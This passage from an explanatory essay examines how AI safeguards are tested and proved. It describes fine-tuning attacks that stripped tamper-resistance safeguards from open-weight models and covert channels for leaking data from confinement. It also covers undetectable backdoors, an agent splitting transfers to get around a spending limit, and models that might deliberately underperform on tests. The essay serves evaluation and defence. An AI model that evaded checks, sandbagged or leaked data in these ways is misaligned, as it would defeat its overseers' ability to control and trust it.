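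The 3/n rule also depends on future attempts resembling the ones in the test. That is a reasonable assumption for a factory that tests a random sample of fuses from a batch, but not for an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and chooses methods to suit it. If an owner tests a safe with a million possible combinations by guessing at random, 300 guesses will almost certainly fail, and 30,000 probably will too. However many guesses fail, the test won't reveal that the combination is written on a note in the desk, which would let a burglar open the safe at the first attempt.

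Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testers can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers may be better than amateurs, especially if they have access that amateurs lack. But once a developer has published the weights, attackers have essentially the same access as testers, and some attackers may have more money.

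### Two safeguards, tested again

RepNoise scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, and TAR trains a model against simulated attacks. Both did well in their developers' tests. Qi and colleagues repeated those tests on the released models. They also used only fine-tuning attacks, and at first they changed almost nothing about the tests.

Fine-tuning programs usually shuffle the training examples into an order determined by a number called the random seed. RepNoise's developers had switched shuffling off, so their attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues switched it on and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers had measured correctly. But at two of the three training speeds, the most successful of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one never given RepNoise.

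The TAR safeguard also looked stronger in its developers' tests than it was. They had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised the model's score on the hazardous biology questions to about 45%, where guessing gets 25%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

If an attack works one time in five, a tester who runs it once will miss it 80% of the time, while an attacker who runs it five times has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

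The RepNoise and TAR developers had each written their own fine-tuning programs. Qi and colleagues switched to a standard one that many programmers have improved over the years and that an attacker would probably use. The model with RepNoise then became as vulnerable as the model without it, and the attacks on TAR became more reliable.

**Fine-tuning settings.** One of the attacks in TAR's original tests succeeded in some runs and failed in others. After Qi and colleagues adjusted two of its settings, it succeeded consistently. The developers hadn't tried that combination, and they could hardly have tried them all, because fine-tuning has many settings and each can take many values.

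A change in prompt format can raise a safeguarded model's score without any fine-tuning. In the usual test, a program shows the model a bare multiple-choice question and checks which answer letter the model rates as most likely. The first public version of TAR scored about 25% on this test. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into the chat format that the underlying model normally uses, let it answer freely, and had people or another model work out which option it had chosen. Its score rose above 45%. Much of the knowledge was already in the model before any attack, but the usual test had missed it.

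TAR's developers had meanwhile found biology text in the data the model was supposed to retain. They released a second version without that text, and changing the format no longer raised the score.

Qi and colleagues also checked whether RepNoise and TAR remove knowledge, as their developers had suggested. As in the Wikipedia experiment on circuit-broken models, harmless training restored abilities that were supposed to be gone. Training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Training the second version of TAR on its retain set largely restored its biology score, though this result is slightly less clear-cut because an earlier form of that set had contained biology text.

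### Damage that the first tests missed

A safeguard can also look better than it is because nobody has measured what it does to the rest of the model. TAR's developers had reported a drop of about ten points in general knowledge. Qi and colleagues tried a wider range of tests, including these:

| Test | No safeguard | TAR, version 1 | TAR, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
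| School maths problems | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Writing short programs | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered, first set | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, second set | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The model could still answer multiple-choice questions correctly fairly often, but it often produced nonsense when it had to write out an answer. The second and third rows show that it had become useless for a lot of ordinary work. A developer who looked only at the first row would think TAR had somewhat reduced the model's abilities.

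The last two rows are more worrying because they show that TAR made the model more likely to help with harmful requests in general. Qi and colleagues think the extra training may have undone some of the model's original refusal training. A developer who tested only for dangerous biology would have released the model without noticing this.

The developers' second version fixed the weakness to chat formatting, but it was also much worse at explaining basic biology. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the answers' perplexity, which is how hard the text is for another language model to predict. Fluent writing tends to score low. The unprotected model's answers scored 3.8, the first version's 5.0 and the second version's 16.4.

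### Why the worst case matters more than the average

TAR's developers summarised their results as an average over many attacks, so the result depended on which attacks they included. Of the 28 attacks in the tests that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 used the same dataset and the same basic approach with different settings. Only two used a very popular form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power, and both defeated the safeguard.

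Suppose the two successful attacks had raised the biology score to 65% and the other 26 had left it at 30%. The average would be 32.5%, which would make the safeguard look effective. Adding ten more variations on the failed attacks would lower the average to 31.8%, although the model would be just as easy to break.

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked for the worst case instead. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had added safeguards, against nine kinds of tampering attack. For each model and attack, a program ran 40 trials to search for the most damaging settings. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers.

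An attack counted only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%. Without such a cap, the search for attacks can find models that comply with every request but have lost almost all their knowledge. When the search maximised harmfulness alone, one model's general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, and a model in that state wouldn't give a criminal much help.

Even with the cap, the worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for every one of the 21 models. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12 compared with the same model without it, the most of any added safeguard. But TAR had already cut the model's general knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. The cap compares the attacked model with the protected one, so it doesn't count damage done by the safeguard.

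A security claim should rest on the worst case, because attackers choose their attack and can share one that works. The average is still useful to developers worried about accidents, since people who fine-tune a model for harmless reasons aren't looking for the most damaging settings. Hossain and colleagues also use the average as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker would have to do.

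Their figures could be too low or too high. Forty trials are only a sample of what an attacker could try, so the true worst case may be higher. But the highest of 40 noisy scores is likely to be partly luck, which testers can correct for by running the winning attack again. The study also covers only refusals, so it doesn't show how models would do if their developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. Most of the tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters. Larger size doesn't seem to help, though, because in a smaller experiment a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter relative under the same kind of attack.

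### Following the model through the attack

Testers usually measure a model before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, point out that this treats a safeguard that holds for 400 training steps the same as one that collapses at step 50, if both end up in the same place. They fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps and stopped every 100 steps to calculate

safety × capability.

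Safety here is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. Because the two are multiplied, a model scores well only when it is safe and useful at the same time. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this product over the whole attack. Judging by the published values, Dahlgren and Muhamed divide it by the length of the attack, so it lies between 0 and 1.

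TAR came last, with 0.145, but it would have ranked near the top if the tests had recorded only safety. Its average safety was 0.917, which means it got about 92% of four-option questions wrong, while guessing would get 75% wrong. A model that does this is probably not giving usable answers at all, and TAR's average capability of 0.144 supports that explanation.

Measurements throughout the attack also showed that models don't decline steadily. Some got worse and then partly recovered, so a single measurement at the end could come at an unusually good or bad moment.

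The rankings should be read more cautiously, because the best score, 0.358, went to Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has no special defence against tampering. A model that never learned much dangerous biology gets a high safety score whether or not a safeguard protects it, so the integral measures the model's behaviour under attack without isolating the safeguard's contribution.

Small differences in score also mean little. A Llama model with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and Dahlgren and Muhamed compare it favourably with an undefended Llama model that scored 0.316. But the undefended model is a slightly newer release, and changing the number of examples per training step moved its score by 0.022, more than four times the supposed advantage of 0.005.

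### Who does the testing

Developers who test their own safeguard are likely to stop once the attacks fail, while outsiders are likely to keep trying until one succeeds. Their results can therefore differ even when both are honest. The developers of RepNoise and TAR, for example, openly reported attacks that defeated their own safeguards.

Research on new defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best last for only several hundred fine-tuning steps (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

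Part of this gap may come from comparing training steps with examples. A training step normally uses a batch of examples, so at 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples is about 310 steps. Hossain and colleagues give both figures in steps when they repeat the finding, which makes the gap look much larger than Casper and colleagues' wording supports. The gap is real for TAR, at least. Its developers claimed it resisted 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues defeated it with attacks of 1,000 steps.

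Public tests of this kind are also rare. As far as Casper and colleagues know, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model for which anyone has reported results from harmful fine-tuning done before release. For the others, the public has no published result from the developer to compare with an outsider's.

### Narrow tests and the attacks they leave out

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* and Kuo and colleagues' attacks on SEAM showed that a safeguard that resists fine-tuning may still fail against methods that don't use it. A tester who tries only one family of attacks learns only about that family, but an attacker can use whichever method is easiest. A narrow threat model is acceptable if the developer states it every time, but "resists fine-tuning" easily becomes "resists tampering" in a press release.

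Even within one family of attacks, the strength of the attack can decide the result. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster to resist a weak attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. On one model, Booster reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack of the same kind, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every defence and setting they tried. A developer could honestly publish the 0.07, and a reader who skipped the description of the attack would greatly overestimate the defence.

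### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

Image recognition researchers have had this problem for years. They study adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. They usually find these changes by following the gradient, which shows how to alter each pixel to increase the classifier's error.

Some defences made the gradient useless for finding misleading images, so the standard attacks failed and the defences appeared to work. But those images still existed, and attackers who found them another way could still fool the classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem in their 2018 paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

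Qi and colleagues cite this history as a warning, and they seem to have found something similar in TAR. When they attacked TAR with some of its developers' own settings, the gradients were enormous in the first few steps and the model's errors rose sharply. They suspect these steps damaged the model so badly that it couldn't learn the biology. Once they kept the early steps stable, the errors fell smoothly and the biology score recovered. If they are right, TAR mostly stopped attackers who didn't notice that their training had gone wrong.

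A tester can often catch this by running the same attack on an unprotected copy and comparing how training goes. If training runs smoothly on the unprotected copy but breaks down at once on the protected one, the next step is to find out why and try to repair the attack. An adaptive attacker would do the same, and Qi and colleagues say that any claim that a defence withstands attackers should rest on attacks designed for that defence.

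Qi and colleagues note that, after a decade of research, defences published at leading conferences still regularly fail when somebody slightly adapts the attack or corrects a detail in the code. As one example, they cite a 2024 paper in which Carlini reports that fixing one line of code breaks a defence called Sabre.

### When the model is too weak to cause harm

Where the possible attacker is the model itself, there is another reason why nothing may go wrong in a test, which is that the model isn't good enough to get past the safeguards. The chance of harm is roughly

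(chance the model tries) × (chance it is able) × (chance the safeguards miss it).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model tries something harmful, a 1% chance that it has the skill to do it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards miss it. The chance of harm is then 0.05%, so the developer will probably see no harm and can't tell from that record that the safeguards are poor. If a later model has an 80% chance of having the skill and nothing else changes, the chance of harm rises to 4%.

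Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers these factors separately when assessing the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It argues that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", presumably meaning the ability to do harm without being caught. It also argues that other measures would probably mitigate catastrophic harm. Overall, Anthropic considered the risk low.

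Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed that argument for METR in October 2026, thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

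If the risk is low only because a model's capabilities are limited, it is still low, and a developer can reasonably rely on that for now. But it won't stay low as models improve, and it may rise without warning. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly as models get larger.

It is also hard to show that a model is too weak. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release and couldn't establish an upper limit on what it could do. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based that judgement partly on trends from earlier models and information from Anthropic.

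Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can never establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain kind. When other researchers gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. "Never" may be too strong for very simple tasks or very small models, but the example shows that a reasonable-looking measurement can be far too low. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test.

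Testers can switch the safeguard off to find out whether the safeguard or the model's own lack of ability stopped a harmful task. If the model still can't do the task, the original test provides no evidence about the safeguard. Testers can also use a stronger attacker, such as a skilled person, or send harmful actions straight to the safeguard, as Fokou did with Parallax. Those results will stay useful for longer because they don't depend on the current model being incompetent.

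### What a good test report states

A reader should be able to work out from a test report what would have happened if the safeguard were weak. For that, the report needs to state:

- **The attacks:** which ones the testers tried, which they left out, and whether they knew how the safeguard worked and could change their methods as they went.
- **The runs:** how many separate runs there were of each attack, how many succeeded, and the worst result as well as the average. If none succeeded, the report should give the 3/n bound and say that it applies only to attempts like those in the test.
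- **The comparison:** how the same attacks did against the same model without the safeguard. An attack that fails there too was never a test of the safeguard.
- **The effort:** the number of examples and training steps, the computing time, the money and the skilled labour, since a large number of steps may still be cheap.
- **The side effects:** how well the protected model does ordinary work, including writing full answers and handling harmless questions close to the forbidden subject.
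- **The version and date:** which copy of the model the testers used. The two versions of TAR had different weaknesses, so a result for one can't stand in for the other.
- **The testers' independence:** who paid for the test, what access the testers had, and who could remove findings or stop publication.

The last item matters even when the testers are independent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they know from these disclosures how much of the conclusion they are taking on trust.

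An entry for the second version of TAR, based on Qi and colleagues' results, might begin like this:

An attacker who has the weights can raise the model's score on hazardous biology questions from about 25% to over 60% within 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. Some attacks that fail on one run succeed when repeated. The safeguard reduces the model's score on school maths problems from 74.4% to 4.8%.

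## What a mathematical proof of isolation covers

Testers can lower their bound on a safeguard's failure rate by making more attempts, but they can never bring it to zero. A mathematical proof can, because it covers every case at once. For example, we can prove that x + 1 is greater than x for every whole number x without testing any numbers. But the largest number an ordinary 32-bit counter can hold is 2,147,483,647, and on many computers adding 1 to it gives a large negative number. The proof is still correct, but it covers whole numbers, not 32-bit counters.

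To prove something about a computer system, people first describe the system mathematically and then prove that the description has the property they want. The proof covers every input and every sequence of events in the description, but it doesn't cover anything the description leaves out, such as heat or a cable that somebody plugs in later.

### The confinement problem

Suppose a customer runs a stranger's program on private data, perhaps to calculate a tax bill. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop such a program from passing the data to the program's owner. If the program gives wrong answers, the customer has them as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign. An AI agent working on a company's files raises the same problem, because it needs the data to do its job.

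Lampson listed several ways for the data to get out. The program could save it in a file that the program's owner can open, or send it in a message. It could hide a few bits in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. It could also make the computer more or less busy, and another program could detect the effect on its own speed. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for passing information. Any effect on the other program's speed, however small, can carry a message with a suitable code.

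A program can't leak if it keeps no memory between runs and never calls another program. Lampson thought this rule impractical, because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, and its designers have to list and block every channel. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

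A cheaper option is to limit how fast a channel can leak. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, recalls that US government guidelines once treated 100 bits per second as a high rate. At that rate, a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 2,500 years to leak:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 100 bits per second = 8 × 10¹⁰ seconds.

At about 100 bits per second, a 512-bit encryption key would take about five seconds to leak. Even at one bit per second, it would take less than nine minutes, so a speed limit can protect a model's weights but not the keys and passwords on the same machine.

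### Separation kernels

A simple way to keep programs apart is to give each one its own computer and install only the cables they need. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, describes a device that encrypts a computer's network traffic. One part handles readable text and another handles the network. They may communicate through the encryption unit or through a bypass for addressing information, which a small program checks. The device is secure if there is no other channel between them.

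Separate computers are expensive, so Rushby proposed a separation kernel, an operating-system core that would run all the programs on one machine without any of them being able to detect that they were sharing it. The kernel can be very small because it only has to keep the programs apart except for the permitted channels, and doesn't have to identify which information is secret. A British government laboratory built one that took up about 5,000 words of memory.

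To prove that there are no extra channels, Rushby cuts the permitted ones. A channel in software is something that one program can write and another can read, so Rushby's method gives each program its own separate copy. If a proof then shows that the programs are completely isolated, the channels Rushby cut must have been the only ones. The proof has to establish two main facts about every operation the machine performs for program A:

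- A sees exactly what it would see on a machine of its own.
- B sees no change at all.

Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation. Devices are a particular problem because many use direct memory access, which lets them read and write memory without going through the processor's protections. The British laboratory banned direct memory access from its system, so nobody had to prove it was safe.

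### Noninterference

Millen once proved that an experimental kernel obeyed a standard set of rules about who could read and write which files. At a meeting just afterwards, the kernel's designer explained how a program handling secrets could signal to another program by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the rules covered access to files but not free disk space.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security by what people can see. Let w be a list of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it. Write wᵤ for what user u sees after the system has carried out the whole list, and P(w) for the same list with every command from group G removed. Group G does not interfere with group H if

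wᵤ = P(w)ᵤ

for every possible list w and every user u in H. In other words, nobody in H can ever tell whether G did anything.

In a small example based on Millen's disk, Alice handles secrets that Bob shouldn't learn. They share a disk with ten blocks, and neither can open the other's files. Each can save one block at a time, and Bob's screen shows how much space he has left. Let a and b be the numbers of blocks that Alice and Bob have used.

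In the first version of the program, they share all ten blocks, so Bob sees 10 − a − b. If Alice saves a block and then Bob does, he sees 8, but without Alice's command he would see 9. The two numbers differ, so the program fails, and Alice can send Bob one bit by saving a block or not.

In the second version each of them gets five blocks, so Bob sees 5 − b. After the same two commands he sees 4, and he still sees 4 if Alice's command is removed. There are infinitely many other lists of commands, but a short proof covers them all. At the start b is 0, and Alice's commands never change it. Bob's command adds 1 to b if b is below 5 and otherwise does nothing, so its effect depends only on b. Removing Alice's commands from any list therefore leaves b the same at every step, so Bob sees the same number with or without them, and the second version passes.

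The program would still pass if the disk became slower for Bob when Alice saved, because the description of what Bob sees doesn't include time. If we added a clock to Bob's screen, the program would fail until somebody hid the delays.

Noninterference can also be too strict. An AI agent that writes a report is meant to affect the person who reads it, so nobody can prove noninterference between the agent and the reader. A developer could prove that the agent affects the outside world only through its reports, but somebody would still have to judge what the reports contain.

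### What has been proved about seL4

The best-known proofs of this kind concern seL4, a small kernel from a research team now at UNSW Sydney. In 2009 the team proved that seL4's code does what its specification requires, which sets it apart from commercial kernels of the same general type. Heiser (2026) points out in *seL4* that such commercial kernels have had critical vulnerabilities, so a small kernel isn't automatically safe.

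According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the full argument has three steps: the specification enforces security, the program code follows the specification, and the machine code follows the program code. Security here includes integrity (a program can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (a program can't obtain another program's information without permission). Not every version of seL4 has all the proofs. The Foundation's *seL4 News* announced in 2026 that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors was complete.

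The people who set up the system still have to configure it correctly. If they give two programs write access to each other's data, the integrity proof doesn't protect either one from the other. Confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately, so information may leak between two programs in the same group.

In more than 15 years, nobody has found a case where seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code departed from the specification. The seL4 Foundation has found defects in every class of unverified code, including code that the verified versions depend on. The Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what else must be true for the proofs to hold.

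| The proofs assume that | What they leave out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level code is correct | About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, and the management of caches (small, fast memories) | A cache operation could crash the kernel until a fix in July 2026 |
| The kernel starts correctly | About 1,200 lines of startup code | Small defects, some of which the Foundation has found |
| The hardware works as described | Faults and tampering | A cosmic ray changes a value in memory |
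| Devices leave protected memory alone | Devices with direct memory access | A misbehaving device overwrites the kernel |
| The description includes every channel for information (confidentiality only) | Timing | One program learns a secret from how fast its own work goes |

The crash in the first row affected every earlier version of seL4 on certain 32-bit Arm processors, including verified ones. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) rates it critical. A second flaw in verified versions could let one program corrupt a particular value belonging to another. Neither flaw contradicts the proofs, which assume that cache maintenance and the low-level switching between programs work correctly, but a verified kernel can still crash when that assumption fails.

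For version 17, the Foundation audited the code that the proofs don't cover, and Anthropic reported some of the problems that were fixed. An attacker has reason to look there too, so the proofs have shortened the search for flaws for both auditors and attackers.

Timing leaks will take longer to fix. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) explains that one program can affect another's speed through the processor's caches, even if they share no data. To prevent this, the kernel has to divide each cache or similar component between the programs, or clear it and wait for a fixed time before switching programs. Most processors lack some of the instructions this requires, and some timing channels were impossible to close on the Intel-type and Arm processors researchers tested. An experimental processor now has the missing features, but the proof that seL4 can use them to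 stop timing leaks is still in progress.

Sison describes another gap, unrelated to hardware. Programmers learn what the kernel does from its manual, but nobody has finished proving that the formal specification implies the manual's English descriptions.

These assumptions matter a lot for AI because large models run on graphics processors, which normally use direct memory access. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* shows that no verified version accounts for the hardware that could restrict that access. A developer could run an agent's commands on a separate machine under seL4 and use the proofs there, but extending the claim of isolation to the machine running the model would take a good deal of further work.

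### Air gaps

An air-gapped computer has no network connection, but it still gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves, which vary with the work it is doing. Guri and colleagues showed in *BitWhisper* (2015) that heat could carry up to 8 bits per hour between two disconnected computers up to 40 centimetres apart.

Leaking a 512-bit key this way would take 64 hours and require hostile software on both computers. No proof about the software would rule out the attack, because a description of software doesn't normally include temperature. Someone who walked into the room could see that the computers were too close together.

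People also carry data across air gaps. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, probably reached disconnected computers on USB drives. An isolated AI laboratory has the same weakness if staff bring in software and take out results, so a claim about its air gap has to cover those transfers.

### Proving things about the software around a model

Nobody knows how to prove much about the behaviour of a large language model, but it is possible to prove things about a small program that checks the model's actions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, describe such a checker. The agent has to express each action in a fixed format, such as a transfer with an amount. Ordinary code turns this into a formula, and a solver, a program that finds out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, examines

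(current state) and (proposed action) and (safety rules).

If these contradict one another, the system blocks the action.

In one example, an agent may send at most 500 in total, and only someone with a high privilege level may change that limit. The agent tries to get around the limit by sending 200 three times. A checker that looks at each transfer separately would approve all three. Wu and colleagues' system keeps a running total, so it blocks the third transfer, which would bring the total to 600.

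The theorem is that if the system starts in a state that satisfies the rules, it stays in such states whatever the agent proposes. The proof goes step by step. A blocked action leaves the state unchanged, and an approved one leads to a new state that satisfies the rules. The theorem doesn't depend on how clever or hostile the model is, which is a big advantage over training a model to behave well.

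The proof holds only if every action goes through the checker and the model can't tamper with the checker or its rules, which are two of the reference monitor's conditions. It also assumes that each approved action does exactly what its formula describes, which will often be the hardest condition to meet. If the agent sends 480 and the bank adds a fee of 30 that the formula doesn't include, the solver finds no contradiction even though 510 leaves the account.

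Mentioning the fee wouldn't be enough if its size were unknown. The solver checks whether the rules *can* hold after the action, and they can if the fee is zero. A safer checker would test whether the rules could be broken, and refuse the action if so. The two tests lead to the same decision when the formula fixes every relevant value, as Wu and colleagues intend. Anyone who extends their design to actions that leave some of these values open should use the second test.

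In the transfer tests, the system sorted every sequence of actions correctly for all five models that produced valid ones. A checker with no memory got half wrong for four of the five models, and an AI judge's accuracy ranged from 43% to 100%. These results show that the software works as intended, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle unforeseen attacks, because the test attacks were attempts to break the rules that the solver checks. Wu and colleagues call the experiments illustrative.

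The paper also acknowledges that the theorem covers violations of the written rules, not unsafe behaviour in general. For example, an agent whose rules allow it to send 500 can send all of it to a fraudster.

### Can anyone prove that an AI causes no harm?

A developer could add a rule against paying fraudsters, but would have to define "fraudster" in terms a solver can check. A rule against causing harm is much harder to define, because the definition would have to settle who counts, how far into the future to look, and what to compare the outcome with. For example, a purchasing agent that cancels a contract may save its own company and bankrupt the supplier. ElBendary separates properties that ordinary code can check exactly, such as whether data has the right format, from judgements about harm, which no fixed specification fully captures.

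Some researchers think that proofs should nevertheless play a central part in AI safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining three things:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

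The guarantee can be a probability. For instance, a verifier might show that, if the world model is right, an AI controlling a power grid has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a blackout. A proof covers situations that nobody thought to test, which matters most if the AI is more capable than its testers or behaves differently when it detects a test. People can also check the proof without trusting whoever produced it.

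In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) replies that proofs are about symbols and that the threats people worry about most are far too complicated to describe accurately enough. To prove that a new molecule won't harm anyone, we would need a detailed description of the human body and of how bodies differ. We would also need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which a proof can't supply.

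Supporters can answer that a world model may include its own uncertainty and be built on cautious assumptions. That helps when people know roughly what they don't know. An AI that avoids every action with uncertain effects might also do too little to be useful.

I think the critics are right about general claims of harmlessness, and seL4 is good evidence for their view. Its description covers about 10,000 lines of human-written code, and problems still appeared in what the description left out. A description of a city or a human body would leave out far more. The case for proofs is much stronger for narrow systems with measurable limits, such as a controller that must keep a pump's pressure within a set range. It is also getting stronger as AI becomes able to write long machine-checked proofs, although such proofs can't correct a wrong model of the world.

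### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Examining a model closely, instead of proving that it is safe, may not reveal everything bad in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that finding a backdoor this way can be impossible in practice. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone with a secret key control a model's output. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that decides on loans. The firm plants a backdoor that lets it make small changes to any application and get it approved.

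Their first result applies to any such classifier, but only if the inspector can't look inside it. The inspector can submit as many applications as time allows, but has practically no chance of finding one on which the classifier differs from the version without the backdoor. The construction uses digital signatures, so triggering the backdoor without the key is as hard as forging a signature.

The second result holds even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data. It covers a particular kind of simple network, whose first layer is a set of random numbers that training never changes. A dishonest firm can hide a backdoor by choosing numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, and no efficient method can distinguish them from truly random ones. So when a thorough inspection finds no backdoor, that isn't always evidence that the model has none, though the result doesn't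 prove that anyone can hide a backdoor in a large language model in the same way.

Both results depend on unproved assumptions. The first requires secure digital signatures, which exist if and only if there are one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). The second requires that continuous learning with errors is hard. This is roughly the problem of finding a hidden direction in noisy data, and researchers have shown that it is at least as hard as certain well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A variant for another type of network assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern in random data.

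"Hard" here means that no algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of short conditions. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the result. The new algorithms take 2^o(n) steps, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. This can still be far more than polynomial, so the advances of 2026 don't overturn the hardness results.

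Suppose an attacker wants to find a 256-bit secret and rewrites the search as a 3-SAT problem. The rewriting adds variables for the steps of the calculation, so there might be 65,536 of them. Even an algorithm that needed only 2^√n steps would then take

2^√65,536 = 2^256 steps,

as many as trying every possible secret. For calculations that need fewer variables, a faster 3-SAT algorithm might save real work, so some estimates of how long a key should be may need revising.

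Another October 2026 advance, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams), matters even less here, because it slightly improves the running times for two problems that computers could already solve in polynomial time. A proof that P equals NP would matter, because it would rule out one-way functions, but whether P equals NP is still an open question.

Still, experts had relied on the exponential time hypothesis for more than two decades, so its failure is a reason to be somewhat less confident about other unproved assumptions. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies say they have restricted access to weaknesses they found, so outsiders can't be sure which assumptions are affected. If the assumptions behind these backdoors failed, inspectors might be able to find the backdoors,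 but the failure of digital signatures would also undermine many other seals.

Meanwhile, the bank can reduce the risk by controlling how the firm trains the model. It could choose the random numbers itself, though it would then need evidence that the firm used them. It can also limit what the model's output can do. If every loan above a certain size needs a second approval from someone who doesn't rely on the model, the backdoor alone can't get one approved, even if nobody finds it.

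## Checking that the sealed system is the one running

A bank that chooses the random numbers for its loan model still has to check that the firm used them. Other seals need a similar check. Testers may attack one version of a model for weeks and find its safeguards sound while customers are using another, because an engineer loaded the wrong file or the company switched to a cheaper version. Relying on the test results therefore requires evidence that the version tested is the one running.

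### Seals on containers and meters

Shippers, electricity companies and nuclear inspectors face this problem whenever they seal something and come back later. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, points out that such a seal, unlike a lock, only provides evidence of tampering.

Roger Johnston ran the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory from 1992 and later continued the work at Argonne National Laboratory. His team tried to open seals and close them again without leaving signs that an inspector would notice. An early paper, Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, covered 94 different seals. By 2010 the team had studied 244, the most expensive of which cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. More than half were used for critical applications, and 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards.

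In results announced by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the team took four minutes on average to defeat a seal, with times ranging from three seconds to two hours. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added less than a second, on average, to the time needed to defeat it.

In most of these attacks, the team opened the seal, resealed it and repaired the damage. An inspector who only checks that the seal is closed will therefore miss them. The inspector has to compare the seal with a record from when it was attached, and has to know what a repair looks like. If a company inspects one seal in five and its inspectors notice 30% of repaired seals, it will catch 6% of break-ins. A better seal that raised the 30% to 40% would bring this to 8%, but inspecting every old seal would bring it to 30%.

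In *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, Johnston (2006) says the best seal depends on factors including personnel, training, the adversaries, the container and the budget. He also says that any seal can be defeated, and that manufacturers, vendors and users tend to greatly overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat.

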